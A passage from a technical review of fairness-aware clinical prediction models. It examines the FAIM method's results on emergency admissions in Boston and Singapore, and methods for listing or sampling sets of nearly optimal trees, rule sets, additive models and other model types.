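The Boston baseline has 16 coefficients, including the intercept, and about 293,000 training visits. With k = 1, the loss increases by only about 0.00003 on average, so the sampled models would all be nearly identical to the fitted one. If the best model's loss were 0.55 (always predicting 50% gives 0.69) and ε₀ were 2.5%, k would have to be around 500 before a typical draw came near the limit. Drawing k at random also helps to fill the set, because draws with the same k tend to have similar losses.

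FAIM then pools the surviving models from all four sets of inputs. Liu and colleagues call the result the integral Rashomon set. Its overall tolerance is larger than ε₀, because a pooled model can be slightly worse than the best model for its own inputs, which can in turn be slightly worse than the baseline. In the preprint, *Fairness-Aware Interpretable Modeling (FAIM) for Trustworthy Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024), the team proves that the overall tolerance is

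ε = (1 + ε₀)² − 1.

An overall tolerance of 5% in loss therefore requires an ε₀ of about 2.47%.

If the 5% applies to AUC instead, the lowest acceptable AUC in Boston is 0.95 × 0.790 = 0.7505. The model the team chose there had an AUC of 0.786, so it lost only about a tenth of what the tolerance allows, but the tolerance did not guarantee so small a loss. The ranking step does not use performance, so on another hospital's data the top-ranked model could well have an AUC close to the minimum.

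### The fairness ranking index

Once the models are in the pool, FAIM ranks them by a single number. For disparities m₁, …, m_J on J fairness measures, the fairness ranking index is

FRI = 1 / (m₁m₂ + m₂m₃ + … + m_J m₁),

and a higher value is better. The idea comes from the radar chart, which puts each measure on its own spoke and joins the points. The sum in the denominator is proportional to the area inside the line, so the top-ranked model is the one with the smallest area.

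Liu and colleagues measure fairness by equal opportunity, equalised odds and the balanced error rate. On the Boston test data, the baseline model has disparities of 0.316, 0.316 and 0.301 on these metrics, with a sum of squares of 0.290 and an index of 3.4. The chosen model has disparities of 0.134, 0.147 and 0.140, with a sum of squares of 0.059 and an index of 16.9.

This combination counts gaps in sensitivity twice. When the sensitivity gap is larger than the false positive gap, equalised odds (the larger of the two) and equal opportunity have the same value, t. If b is the balanced error gap, the sum is then t² + 2tb. The false positive gap affects the ranking only through b, where differences in missed patients can partly offset it. A hospital mainly concerned about missed admissions might accept that weighting, but it should do so knowingly.

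The index is also undefined when all the products are zero. With these three measures, that happens only if equalised odds holds exactly, because equal sensitivity and an equal balanced error rate together imply equal false positive rates. A useful model will hardly ever meet this condition on real data, although a model that flags nobody does. Ranking models by the sum itself, smallest first, would avoid the division.

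Liu and colleagues suggest that users could add statistical parity as a fourth measure, but this causes a more practical problem. With four measures, the sum equals (m₁ + m₃)(m₂ + m₄), which depends on the order of the spokes. Disparities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3 give 0.16 in that order and 0.12 if the small and large ones alternate. Two analysts using the same candidate models and measures could therefore select different models.

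### Two emergency departments

The Boston data come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a public database of emergency visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Liu and colleagues excluded patients under 18 from the Boston data, and patients under 21 and non-residents from the Singapore data. The admission rates below are calculated from counts in the preprint's supplement.

| | Boston | Singapore General Hospital |
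|---|---|---|
| Years | 2011–2019 | 2008–2020 |
| Visits | 418,100 | 1,716,830 |
| Admitted | 47% | 37% |
| Admission rate by race | White 53%, Asian 39%, Black 39%, Hispanic 35%, others 43% | Chinese 41%, Malay 38%, Indian 31%, others 24% |
| Admission rate by sex | Women 44%, men 51% | Women 38%, men 37% |
| Subgroups by race and sex | 10 | 8 |

Besides age, race and sex, the models used temperature, blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and the triage score. The Boston models also used a pain score and the number of hospital stays in the past year, and the Singapore models used the number of emergency visits.

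The team split each dataset at random. They generated the models on 70% of the visits, chose among them on another 10%, and measured the result on the remaining 20%. Choosing and measuring on separate visits keeps the selection from inflating the results, although all the visits come from the same hospital and the same years.

FAIM produced 800 nearly optimal models for each hospital. An interactive chart shows how fair each model is, and users can hover over one to see its details or zoom in on the top ten. In Boston, nine of the top ten models left out both race and sex, and the tenth left out only race. In Singapore, all of the top ten left out race, and four also left out sex. None of the bottom 100 in Singapore left out race.

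The team chose the top-ranked model in both places. The Boston model uses neither race nor sex, which they considered appropriate given known disparities in American emergency care. The Singapore model keeps sex, because leaving it out made little difference and clinicians had not detected sex bias in admissions there. These reasons are sensible, but both times they supported the model that the index already ranked first, so the results do not show whether clinicians reviewing the top models would choose a better one.

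### Results against seven alternatives

Liu and colleagues compared FAIM with the baseline and six other methods. The simplest refits the logistic regression without race and sex. Reweighing gives each training record a weight that removes the association between subgroup and outcome. Reductions trains the model under an explicit fairness constraint, and Fair-GLM adds a fairness penalty to the regression. Equalised-odds post-processing randomly changes some of a finished model's yes-or-no predictions, with different probabilities for different groups. Adnet is a neural network trained against a second network that predicts the sensitive attributes.

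Each disparity below is the range across all subgroups by race and sex, so a disparity of 0.316 in sensitivity means that sensitivity was 31.6 percentage points higher in the best-served subgroup than in the worst-served one.

**Boston**

| | Equal opportunity | Equalised odds | Balanced error rate | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.301 | 0.790 | 0.715 | 0.724 |
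| Without race and sex | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.155 | 0.787 | 0.707 | 0.729 |
| FAIM | 0.134 | 0.147 | 0.140 | 0.786 | 0.725 | 0.711 |
| Reweighing | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.183 | 0.789 | 0.709 | 0.731 |
| Reductions | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.706 | 0.657 | 0.755 |
| Fair-GLM | 0.146 | 0.151 | 0.148 | 0.786 | 0.719 | 0.715 |
| Equalised-odds post-processing | 0.734 | 0.734 | 0.554 | 0.594 | 0.335 | 0.852 |
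| Adnet | 0.158 | 0.189 | 0.174 | 0.743 | 0.703 | 0.660 |

**Singapore**

| | Equal opportunity | Equalised odds | Balanced error rate | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.237 | 0.804 | 0.713 | 0.753 |
| Without race and sex | 0.252 | 0.252 | 0.209 | 0.803 | 0.720 | 0.744 |
| FAIM | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.195 | 0.802 | 0.719 | 0.746 |
| Reweighing | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.212 | 0.803 | 0.712 | 0.750 |
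| Reductions | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.664 | 0.542 | 0.785 |
| Fair-GLM | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0.216 | 0.802 | 0.716 | 0.747 |
| Equalised-odds post-processing | 0.685 | 0.685 | 0.490 | 0.601 | 0.327 | 0.875 |
| Adnet | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.337 | 0.748 | 0.695 | 0.673 |

Compared with the baseline, FAIM reduced the three disparities by 53.5% to 57.6% in Boston and by 17.7% to 21.7% in Singapore. The loss in performance was very small. At Boston's admission rate, the change in sensitivity and specificity amounts to about five fewer missed admissions and seven more false alarms per 1,000 visits. Large gaps remain, though. In Singapore, sensitivity was still 23 percentage points higher for the best-served subgroup than for the worst-served one.

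Liu and colleagues also measured the gaps by race and by sex separately. In Boston, the gap in sensitivity by race fell from 25.1 to 12.2 points, and the gap by sex from 7.4 to 1.8. In Singapore, the gap by race fell from 26.4 to 21.1 points. The gaps by sex there were already tiny, but one of them, the gap in specificity, grew from 0.8 to 2.7 points. The improvement by race outweighs this small increase, but a single index can easily hide such a shift.

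The team that designed FAIM ran both tests, and both concern emergency medicine. Liu and colleagues call for validation in other clinical areas. Their code is public, and researchers who complete ethics training and sign a data use agreement can get the Boston data and rerun that half of the study.

### How much comes from leaving out race and sex

Leaving out race and sex reduced the equal opportunity gap in Boston from 0.316 to 0.159, which accounted for 86% of FAIM's improvement. In Singapore, it reduced the gap from 0.299 to 0.252, or 72% of the improvement. On the other two measures, it accounted for 91% to 93% of the improvement in Boston and 67% to 72% in Singapore.

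In the Boston comparison, FAIM's chosen model also leaves out both attributes, so the two models differ only in their coefficients, which are the best-fitting ones in one model and sampled in the other. Leaving out the attributes, which takes one line of code, had already narrowed the equal opportunity gap by 15.7 points, and sampling 800 models narrowed it by another 2.5. Sampling barely changed the gap in specificity by race, which was 13.0 points without it and 12.9 with it.

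Liu and colleagues call FAIM's advantage over leaving out the attributes notable, and put it at 7.6% to 15.7% in Boston and about 7% in Singapore, as percentages of the gap that remained. The preprint gives a lower range for Boston, 6.6% to 9.5%, but its results table lists the same disparities as the published paper, and those disparities yield the published percentages.

Removing race helps so much because it prevents the model from scoring White patients higher than Hispanic patients whose other inputs are the same. In the Boston records, 53% of visits by White patients ended in admission, compared with 35% of visits by Hispanic patients. Some of that difference reflects age and illness, which other inputs capture, but a model that includes race can add the remainder to every White patient's score. At a single threshold, it then flags more White patients, both correctly and incorrectly,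 which raises its sensitivity and false positive rate for them.

The result may not hold for other tasks. If a disease develops differently in two groups, a model that ignores the attribute may predict worse for one of them and widen the gap. FAIM helps here because it tries every combination and shows the analyst which one does best. A fairness score cannot settle the separate dispute over whether a hospital should use race as an input at all.

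A search that moves the coefficients towards smaller fairness gaps might find a fairer logistic regression than random sampling did, at the same AUC. Dai and colleagues found that random members of a Rashomon set were usually far less fair than the fairest one. Their models were arbitrary lists of predictions, so the comparison is loose, but 800 random draws in a space of ten or more dimensions probably miss the fairest model too.

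### How strong the competition was

In Boston, Fair-GLM nearly matched FAIM, with the same AUC and disparities within 1.2 points. In Singapore, Fair-GLM did slightly worse than leaving out race and sex. Reweighing came closest to FAIM there, within one point on equal opportunity and with a marginally higher AUC, but it did much less well in Boston. FAIM's advantage over these two methods is therefore mostly its consistency, since it came out slightly ahead at both hospitals, while the next-closest method was different at each.

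Reductions is the one method that made the groups much more equal than FAIM did. Liu and colleagues discount it because performance fell, and the drop in AUC from 0.790 to 0.706 in Boston does look severe. But the two AUCs are not comparable. Reductions gave only yes-or-no predictions, and the AUC of a yes-or-no prediction is just

(sensitivity + specificity) / 2.

For Reductions in Boston, that is (0.657 + 0.755) / 2 = 0.706, which matches the table. The other models' AUCs use their full range of predicted risks, which gives a higher number for equally good decisions. Calculated the same way as for Reductions, the Boston baseline scores 0.720 and FAIM 0.718. Reductions therefore lost about 1.4 points compared with the baseline and cut the equal opportunity gap from 31.6 points to 3.7.

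The comparison slightly disadvantages Reductions, because the team set the thresholds for the baseline and FAIM by Youden's J, which maximises the average being compared. In Singapore, Reductions lost about seven points by the same measure, so the objection to it holds there. A hospital anywhere that wants a risk estimate for each patient has good reason to prefer FAIM. If it only needs a yes-or-no flag, the Boston results favour Reductions much more than the AUC column suggests.

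Equalised-odds post-processing seems to have gone wrong. It is meant to equalise sensitivity and false positive rates, but it widened the sensitivity gap from 0.316 to 0.734 in Boston and from 0.299 to 0.685 in Singapore. Liu and colleagues attribute its weak results to the random changes it makes, which they say work less well with many subgroups. But chance can't explain a gap of that size. Asian patients, the smallest racial group in Boston, have about 1,400 admissions in the test data, roughly 700 for each sex, and chance would normally change sensitivity in such a subgroup by only a few percentage points.

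Randomly changing predictions can always equalise error rates, if necessary by giving every patient the same chance of being flagged. An implementation that balanced two broad groups and ignored the other subgroups might produce numbers like these. Whatever the cause, outperforming this method is weak evidence for FAIM. The comparison also omits setting a separate threshold for each group, a simple alternative that worked well for Rodolfa and colleagues outside medicine.

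### What changed inside the models

FAIM uses Shapley additive explanations (SHAP) to show clinicians how the importance of each input differs between the original model and the fairer one. SHAP divides the difference between one patient's prediction and the average prediction into contributions from each input, which add up exactly to that difference. If the patient's inputs are revealed one at a time, each changes the expected prediction by an amount that depends on the order. SHAP averages this amount over all possible orders to get the input's contribution.

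For logistic regression this becomes very simple if the contributions are on the scale of z and the inputs are independent of one another:

contribution of input j = βⱼ (xⱼ − average of xⱼ).

If the coefficient for age is 0.04 per year and the average age is 53, age adds 0.04 × 17 = 0.68 to the score of a 70-year-old and subtracts 0.04 × 13 = 0.52 from that of a 40-year-old. The average absolute contribution over many patients is the input's overall importance. Liu and colleagues prefer this to comparing coefficients, because a coefficient per year of age and one for a triage category are on different scales.

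The triage score remained important in both cities. In Boston, the main change apart from the removal of race and sex was that the pain score counted for less. The team points out that descriptions of pain may carry sex bias, which would make this a welcome change. This is plausible, but SHAP shows only that the model relies less on pain, not that the earlier reliance was unfair or how much of the smaller gap is due to this change.

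Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, tested more generally whether fairness adjustments change such rankings. They trained four types of model with and without an equalised odds constraint, using the Reductions method from the comparison above rather than FAIM. They then compared the two SHAP rankings by rank correlation, where 1 means the order did not change.

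On data about urinary tract infections in young children, the correlation was 0.96 for logistic regression and 0.61 for a neural network. With seven inputs, 0.96 corresponds to two neighbouring inputs swapping places in the ranking. Logistic regression was about as stable on data about bleeding in patients who take anticoagulants (0.96) and on criminal justice data (0.95). The bleeding results need some caution because the test data do not reflect ordinary patients. Only 2.3% of the patients had a major bleed, but the reported precision and sensitivity imply that about half of the test cases did.

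Anderson and Visweswaran treat some of the correlations as evidence that the rankings changed, because a test could not rule out a true correlation of zero. That inference is too strong, since with seven inputs even a correlation of 0.89 can miss a strict significance level. The correlations are more informative than the test results, and they support using logistic regression where clinicians want stable explanations.

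A model's predictions can get worse even when its explanation stays stable. In the infection data, the logistic regression's accuracy fell from 73% to 64% while its SHAP ranking barely changed. Clinicians comparing two FAIM models therefore need the performance figures next to the SHAP chart.

FAIM also gives an odds ratio with a confidence interval for each input, because clinical researchers are used to reading models that way. These intervals are less reliable than they look. A confidence interval usually describes how a fitted coefficient would vary if the researchers collected new data, but FAIM draws coefficients at random and selects among the draws for fairness, and the interval formula doesn't account for that selection. Liu and colleagues list the intervals among the things they want to improve.

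### Calibration and a second study of the same task

Liu and colleagues give no calibration results in the main text or in the preprint's supplement. This gap is important because FAIM's choices could easily disturb calibration. When a logistic regression includes an indicator for each racial group, ordinary fitting makes the average predicted risk in each group equal to that group's admission rate in the training data. Without race among the inputs, fitting doesn't guarantee this match, and the average prediction will probably be too high for some groups and too low for others.

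Random changes to the coefficients can add to the problem, and the tolerance gives limited protection. A tolerance in AUC gives none, since AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients. A tolerance in logistic loss is better but still allows large errors. If the best model's loss is 0.55, a tolerance of 5% allows an increase of 0.0275, while predicting 39% for a patient whose true risk is 50% adds 0.025 to the expected loss. A model could therefore be off by around ten points for many patients and still count as nearly optimal.

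This matters a great deal if staff compare predicted risks to decide who gets the next bed, but it may not matter much if they only see a flag. Past admission decisions may also have been unfair, which is a reason not to match the records too closely. But a hospital should at least know how far each candidate model's predictions differ from what happened in each subgroup, and it could easily calculate this for the top ten models before choosing one.

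*Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* does measure calibration, on the same task and partly on the same database. It covers 160,016 adult visits from the Boston database and 22,222 visits to Boston Children's Hospital. The researchers compared adjusting for race and gender separately with adjusting for combined groups, such as Asian men.

They used two methods, multicalibration and fairness-oriented multiobjective optimisation. Multicalibration takes a finished model and sorts its predictions within each group into bins, such as all risks from 0.7 to 0.8. It corrects the predictions in any bin where the average prediction and the observed admission rate differ by more than one percentage point, and repeats this until no such bin remains, skipping bins with less than 0.1% of the patients. Fairness-oriented multiobjective optimisation trains models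 to have high balanced accuracy and a low false negative rate in whichever group has the highest one. Making results worse for a well-served group doesn't improve either of these objectives, whereas it can improve FAIM's measures by narrowing the gap between groups.

The researchers repeated each experiment 100 times with different random splits. The figures below are averages over the combined groups. Calibration error is the average distance between predicted risks and observed admission rates.

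| | No adjustment | Race and gender separately | Combined groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, adults | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| Calibration error, children | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.080 |
| False negative rate, adults | 0.142 | 0.132 | 0.125 |

In the children's data, the adjustment for combined groups lowered the false negative rate from 0.108 to 0.102. Some adult groups benefited more than average. For Asian men, the calibration error was 0.091 when the adjustment treated race and gender separately and 0.062 when it used combined groups. The estimates for the smallest groups, with a few hundred visits, are too noisy to draw many conclusions from.

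These results support scoring fairness across combinations of race and sex, as FAIM does. In Liu and colleagues' own baseline for Boston, the sensitivity gap was 25.1 points by race and 7.4 by sex, but 31.6 across the combined subgroups, so looking at race alone would have understated the gap.

The adult models in this study had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.790 for Liu and colleagues' baseline. The figures are not directly comparable because the patient groups differ, with 30% of visits ending in admission in this study and 47% in Liu and colleagues'. But the adult models also used the patient's main complaint, which the FAIM models did not have, and the researchers found largely consistent results with logistic regression. The extra inputs may therefore explain more of the difference than the more flexible type of model does. A hospital might gain more by adding the main complaint to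 its baseline than it would lose by choosing any of FAIM's fairer models.

The researchers ran the two methods as separate experiments and did not examine trade-offs between the two kinds of fairness. They therefore did not show how choosing a model for its equal error rates, as FAIM does, affects calibration.

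## Listing or sampling good models of other types

FAIM draws models at random by varying their coefficients. This doesn't work for a decision tree, which sorts patients by a sequence of yes-or-no questions and has no coefficients. But the number of small trees is finite, so a computer can in principle list every one that is good enough. Researchers can now do this for trees and rule sets, and they can closely approximate the full set of good additive models. For boosted trees and neural networks, they can still only sample good models.

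### Listing every good decision tree

Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, introduced TreeFARMS, the first method to list the complete set for trees. It scores each tree by

objective = share of wrong predictions + λ × number of leaves.

A leaf is an end point of the tree, where the model makes its prediction. The penalty λ keeps trees small. The tolerance is relative and applies to the penalised error.

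TreeFARMS builds trees piece by piece, because checking every possible tree would take far too long. With ten yes-or-no inputs, there are more than 9 × 10^20 trees with at most four questions before a prediction. For each unfinished tree, TreeFARMS calculates the lowest objective that any completed version could have. If that lower bound is above the limit, it discards the unfinished tree and every tree that could grow from it.

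An invented example with 100 emergency patients and two inputs is small enough to work through by hand.

| | Patients | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent, over 65 | 30 | 27 |
| Urgent, 65 or under | 20 | 8 |
| Not urgent, over 65 | 20 | 9 |
| Not urgent, 65 or under | 30 | 3 |

If λ is 0.02, each leaf counts as two errors. The best tree then has an objective of 29 errors, and a tolerance of 5% sets the limit at 30.45.

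Some trees split first on urgency and then flag all urgent patients. That leaf makes 15 errors, and the tree has at least two leaves, which add 4, for a total of 19, well within the limit. But the non-urgent patients will add at least 12 more errors, because the hospital admitted 9 of the 20 older ones and 3 of the 30 younger ones, and no tree can separate patients with identical inputs. The lower bound is therefore 31, which is above the limit, so TreeFARMS discards the unfinished tree. Here that removes only two complete trees, but with more inputs one such step can remove billions.

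Another check is based on the effect of adding one more question. If a tree's first question is about age and it flags everyone over 65, its lower bound is 29, so it may stay. Any further question would add a leaf and raise the bound to 31, so the search doesn't extend the tree.

With two inputs there are only nine trees. The last column gives the statistical parity gap in percentage points, with age as the sensitive attribute.

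| Tree | Errors | Leaves | Objective, in errors | Gap by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions, flag nobody | 47 | 1 | 49 | 0 |
| Urgency only | 27 | 2 | 31 | 20 |
| Urgency, then age if urgent | 23 | 3 | 29 | 60 |
| Urgency, then age if not urgent | 27 | 3 | 33 | 20 |
| Urgency, then age for everyone | 23 | 4 | 31 | 60 |
| Age only | 25 | 2 | 29 | 100 |
| Age, then urgency if over 65 | 23 | 3 | 29 | 60 |
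| Age, then urgency if 65 or under | 25 | 3 | 31 | 100 |
| Age, then urgency for everyone | 23 | 4 | 31 | 60 |

Three trees meet the 5% limit, but two of them flag exactly the same patients, so the three offer only two distinct sets of predictions. The smallest gap among them is 60 points. Raising the limit to 10% adds the tree that uses only urgency, which has a gap of 20 points. This tree makes 27 errors, compared with 23 for the most accurate trees, but its objective is only 7% above the best because it has fewer leaves. A hospital that uses a penalised objective should therefore check the loss of accuracy separately.

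Rashomon sets for real data are much larger. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, Xin and colleagues found 10^12 trees within 15% of the best objective at one setting of λ. TreeFARMS saves memory by grouping subtrees that have the same objective. If the set still takes too much memory, TreeFARMS can draw models from it uniformly at random.

Uncommon outcomes are harder to handle because accuracy is then a poor guide. Xin and colleagues prove that a large enough set based on accuracy contains every tree that does well on the balanced error rate (here the mean of the false positive and false negative rates). In their simplest condition, the limit on the accuracy objective is 2q times the limit on the balanced objective, where q is the share of the more common outcome. If 14% of patients have the outcome and the hospital wants a balanced objective of at most 0.30, the accuracy limit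 must be 2 × 0.86 × 0.30 = 0.52. The guarantee is correct, but the search could discard almost nothing at this limit. With λ = 0.01, every tree of depth five or less would meet it, as long as each leaf predicts the more common outcome among its patients.

### Faster searches for trees

TreeFARMS returns its trees in no useful order, and users have to choose the tolerance beforehand. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) introduces SORTD, which lists the trees from best to worst. SORTD keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each side of a question. Suppose the best two subtrees on the left have objectives of 0.10 and 0.40, and the best two on the right have 0.10 and 0.32. The best combination scores 0.20. Replacing the left subtree with its runner-up gives 0.50, and replacing the right one gives 0.42, so SORTD returns the combination scoring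 0.42 next and keeps the other for later.

With SORTD, users can stop after a chosen number of trees, for example the best thousand, without guessing a tolerance. This helps because the same tolerance can produce sets of very different sizes. Arslan and colleagues needed a tolerance of 16% to get ten trees on thyroid disease data, but the same tolerance gave more than a million on heart scan data. In their tests, SORTD was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS.

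They also tried SORTD on a fairness problem, using 45,715 hospital records of patients with diabetes. The task was to find the best tree that asks at most three questions in a row and whose sensitivity differs between racial groups by no more than one percentage point. SORTD took 58 seconds. Because it lists trees from best to worst, the first one that meets the fairness limit is the best that does. If the outcome is uncommon, though, that tree could again be one that flags nobody.

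Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, gave up the guarantee of finding every qualifying tree to make the search faster. TreeFARMS calculates the best score an unfinished tree could reach. PRAXIS instead finishes the tree with a quick heuristic and discards it if its score is above the limit. This removes far more of the search space, and every tree PRAXIS returns qualifies, but it loses a good tree whenever the heuristic finishes it badly.

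On 22 datasets with a complete list for comparison, PRAXIS found at least 98% of the trees on average. On a diabetes dataset with 253,680 records and 33 yes-or-no inputs, it found all of them in 0.8 seconds, using 0.3 gigabytes of memory. TreeFARMS took nine minutes and used 28 gigabytes. SORTD used only about one gigabyte but took eleven minutes, so whether it is faster than TreeFARMS depends on the data.

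All three methods need yes-or-no inputs, which is awkward in medicine, where someone has to decide in advance whether "older" means over 65 or over 75. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, removes this restriction. The team found that using a few coarse cut-offs can miss good trees and important inputs, and can hide the fact that good trees disagree about some patients.

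ArborEnum covers every possible cut-off without testing most of them, because moving a cut-off past k patients changes the number of errors by at most k. If a tree with a cut-off at age 70 exceeds the limit by ten errors, moving the cut-off past fewer than ten patients cannot bring the tree within the limit. On bank marketing data, the exact version took almost six hours and a heuristic version took six seconds. On each of 20 datasets, the heuristic version found at least 94.5% of the trees on average.

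### Additive models and bedside scores

A generalised additive model is like a logistic regression in which each input has its own curve in place of a single coefficient:

z = ω₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p).

Each curve is usually a series of steps. For example, the age curve might subtract 0.5 from the score for patients under 40, add nothing between 40 and 65, and add 0.8 above 65. Clinicians can inspect the whole model as a set of small graphs.

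Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, describe the set of good models as a region in the space of step heights. Near the best model ω\*, the loss is approximately

L(ω) ≈ L(ω\*) + ½ (ω − ω\*)ᵀ H (ω − ω\*),

where the matrix H describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. If θ is the highest loss allowed, the good models are those with

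(ω − ω\*)ᵀ H (ω − ω\*) ≤ 2(θ − L(ω\*)).

This region is an ellipse for two coefficients and an ellipsoid for more. Suppose two correlated inputs give H ones on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, and the right-hand side is 0.02. The two coefficients can then rise together by only 0.07 each, but if one rises while the other falls, each can move by up to 0.32, more than four times as far. FAIM's random draws also tend to produce shifts in opposite directions.

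The formula is approximate, so Zhong and colleagues use it as a starting point. They enlarge and reshape the ellipsoid as far as they can while almost all random points inside it still meet the true limit on the loss. The final ellipsoid covers most of the Rashomon set and includes few models that don't belong to it.

An ellipsoid has an advantage over a sample of models because analysts can use it to answer some questions by calculation. If clinicians insist that predicted risk must never fall with age, a standard optimisation finds the model that meets this requirement and is closest to the ellipsoid's centre. The hospital can use that model if it lies inside the ellipsoid. Merging neighbouring steps to simplify a curve amounts to taking a flat slice through the ellipsoid, and the slice is another ellipsoid with a known formula. But the ellipsoid is built for one chosen set of steps and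 contains no models with finer steps.

Many bedside tools are risk scores, which are simpler still. Each finding adds a whole number of points, such as two for age over 75 or three for low blood pressure, and a table converts the total into a risk. *FasterRisk* (2022) produces a collection of such scores within minutes. It finds a logistic regression with few inputs and limits on the size of the coefficients, builds a pool of different models that perform about as well, and then turns their coefficients into whole numbers.

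The last step, rounding the coefficients to whole numbers, can distort the model. Coefficients of 0.62, 0.31 and 1.18 round to 1, 0 and 1, which drops the second input. If they are first multiplied by 3.2, they round to 2, 1 and 4, which is close to the original proportions. *FasterRisk* tries several multipliers and rounds the coefficients one after another. The resulting collection gives experts several good scores to choose from, but it may not include the fairest one.

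Of these model types, risk scores have the clearest link to clinical practice. Arslan and colleagues cite two studies that used diverse models from a Rashomon set to support decisions in healthcare. *Fast and interpretable mortality risk scores for critical care patients* (2025) is about risk scores, and *Exploration of the Rashomon set assists trustworthy explanations for medical data* (2024) is about how models explain their predictions.

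### Rule sets and how large a sample needs to be

A rule set flags a patient if at least one of its rules applies, such as "over 75 and low oxygen". In *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024) list all good rule sets using a search much like the one for trees. They score a rule set by its share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. Adding a rule can only flag more patients, so it can never remove a false alarm. If the false alarms and penalty of an unfinished rule set together already exceed the limit, the search can discard every larger set that starts with the same rules.

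Researchers have developed a way to sample almost evenly from sets too large to list. The method imposes random conditions, such as "the model must use an even number of rules from this list". About half of the models satisfy each condition, so roughly one model in 1,000 remains after ten conditions. The program then lists the remaining models and picks one at random, which gives each good model nearly the same chance of selection.

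The same trick also estimates how many good models there are, and that estimate can be used to test a sampler. On voting data with 364 good rule sets, this method gave an estimate of 364. A faster sampler from the same paper gave 289, and importance sampling, a general statistical technique, gave 701.

Ciaperoni and colleagues also tested whether a sample is enough to find a fair model, using COMPAS with sex as the sensitive attribute. They drew samples of 10%, 20% and 40% from the full Rashomon set of 1,409 rule sets. They counted a model as fair if its disparity was in the lowest quarter of the full set, and chose the fair model with the best objective from each sample. On test data, these models performed almost as well as the one chosen from the full set, and the difference shrank as the samples grew. For statistical parity, the difference was not significant even with the 10% sample.

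This result is useful, but the test was easy because a quarter of the models were fair by definition. A 10% sample, which is 141 models, therefore contains about 35 fair ones. A hospital that wants the single fairest model has only a 10% chance of finding it in that sample, and about a 77% chance of finding at least one of the fairest 14. In the experiment, estimates of the lowest disparity varied between samples, while estimates of the median and highest disparity were accurate even with 10% samples.

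For very large sets, the number of models drawn matters more than the percentage. About 140 models drawn with equal probability from a billion would have about the same chance of including one from the fairest 1%. But the very fairest models may be much fairer than the rest of that 1%.

The definition of a good model was also loose enough to include models that a hospital would be unlikely to consider nearly equal. In one example from the same data, accuracy within the set ranged from 56% to 65%, while predicting that nobody reoffends would be right about 55% of the time.

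### Boosted trees and neural networks

Gradient boosting, which is popular for hospital records and other tabular data, adds up the predictions of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The simplest way to get several good boosted models is to retrain the whole series with different random settings and keep the models that meet the tolerance.

*RashomonGB* (Hsu, Brugere and colleagues, 2024) reduces the training needed to produce many models. In each round, it trains several candidate trees on the same remaining errors, then builds models by combining one candidate from every round. With m candidates in each of T rounds, this gives m^T models from m × T trees. Ten candidates in each of ten rounds give ten billion models from 100 trees, whereas retraining the whole series for each model would give only ten models from the same number of trees. On more than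 20 datasets, RashomonGB did better than existing approaches at selecting models under fairness constraints.

Ten billion combinations are less varied than they sound, because they are all built from the same 100 trees. Losses can also add up over the rounds. If each candidate may be worse than the best by up to ε, the finished model may be worse by as much as Tε after T rounds, so developers still need to check it against the overall tolerance.

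Neural networks have far too many possible weights to list, and developers have several ways to sample them:

- Changing the random seed alters the starting weights and the order in which the network sees the data. Each new model requires a full training run.
- Retraining on resampled data draws a new dataset from the old one, with some patients repeated and others missing. Each model is then fitted to slightly different data, so developers should check its performance on the original data.
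- Dropout at prediction time switches off random parts of a trained network. Each pattern gives a slightly different model with no further training.
- Weight perturbation adds small random changes to the weights of a trained network and keeps the versions that still perform well. It resembles FAIM's sampling of coefficients, but with perhaps millions of weights.

None of these methods samples the good models evenly. Training tends to produce certain kinds of solution, while dropout and perturbation produce networks close to the one they started from. Even if a hundred such networks all disadvantage the same group, there may be a fairer network that none of these methods reached.

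Trees are one of the few model types for which all the good models can be listed, so they show how much resampling can miss. Xin and colleagues ran TreeFARMS and several ordinary methods for 46 seconds on a small artificial dataset. TreeFARMS found about 100 million good trees. A Bayesian sampler found 488 different trees, and methods that retrain on random parts of the data found about 20,000, most of which did not qualify as good. The share of good models that resampling misses may be quite different for neural networks, but nobody can list all the good networks to check.

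### Hospitals that cannot pool their data

In federated learning, several hospitals train a shared model while each keeps its own patient records. This makes it harder to find a Rashomon set, but the hospitals can easily check a candidate model. Each one counts the model's errors in every patient group and shares only the counts. Adding up the counts gives the same accuracy and disparities as pooling the records would, although very small counts could reveal something about individual patients.

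The hospitals also have to agree on what counts as nearly optimal. Suppose one has 9,000 patients and another has 1,000, and a fairer model makes 20 extra errors at the first and 80 at the second. Its accuracy falls by one percentage point over all 10,000 patients, which a one-point tolerance would allow, but by eight points at the smaller hospital. Requiring the model to meet the tolerance at every hospital would prevent this but leave fewer models to choose from.

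The search is harder to share between hospitals because the methods for trees need error counts for an enormous number of patient subgroups. One hospital could list the models and the others could score them, but this would miss any model that does well overall and falls outside the first hospital's tolerance.

### Comparing the methods

| Model type | Method | Complete or partial | Cost | Use with health data |
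|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | FAIM | Partial | Low, one check of performance per draw | Emergency admissions in Boston and Singapore |
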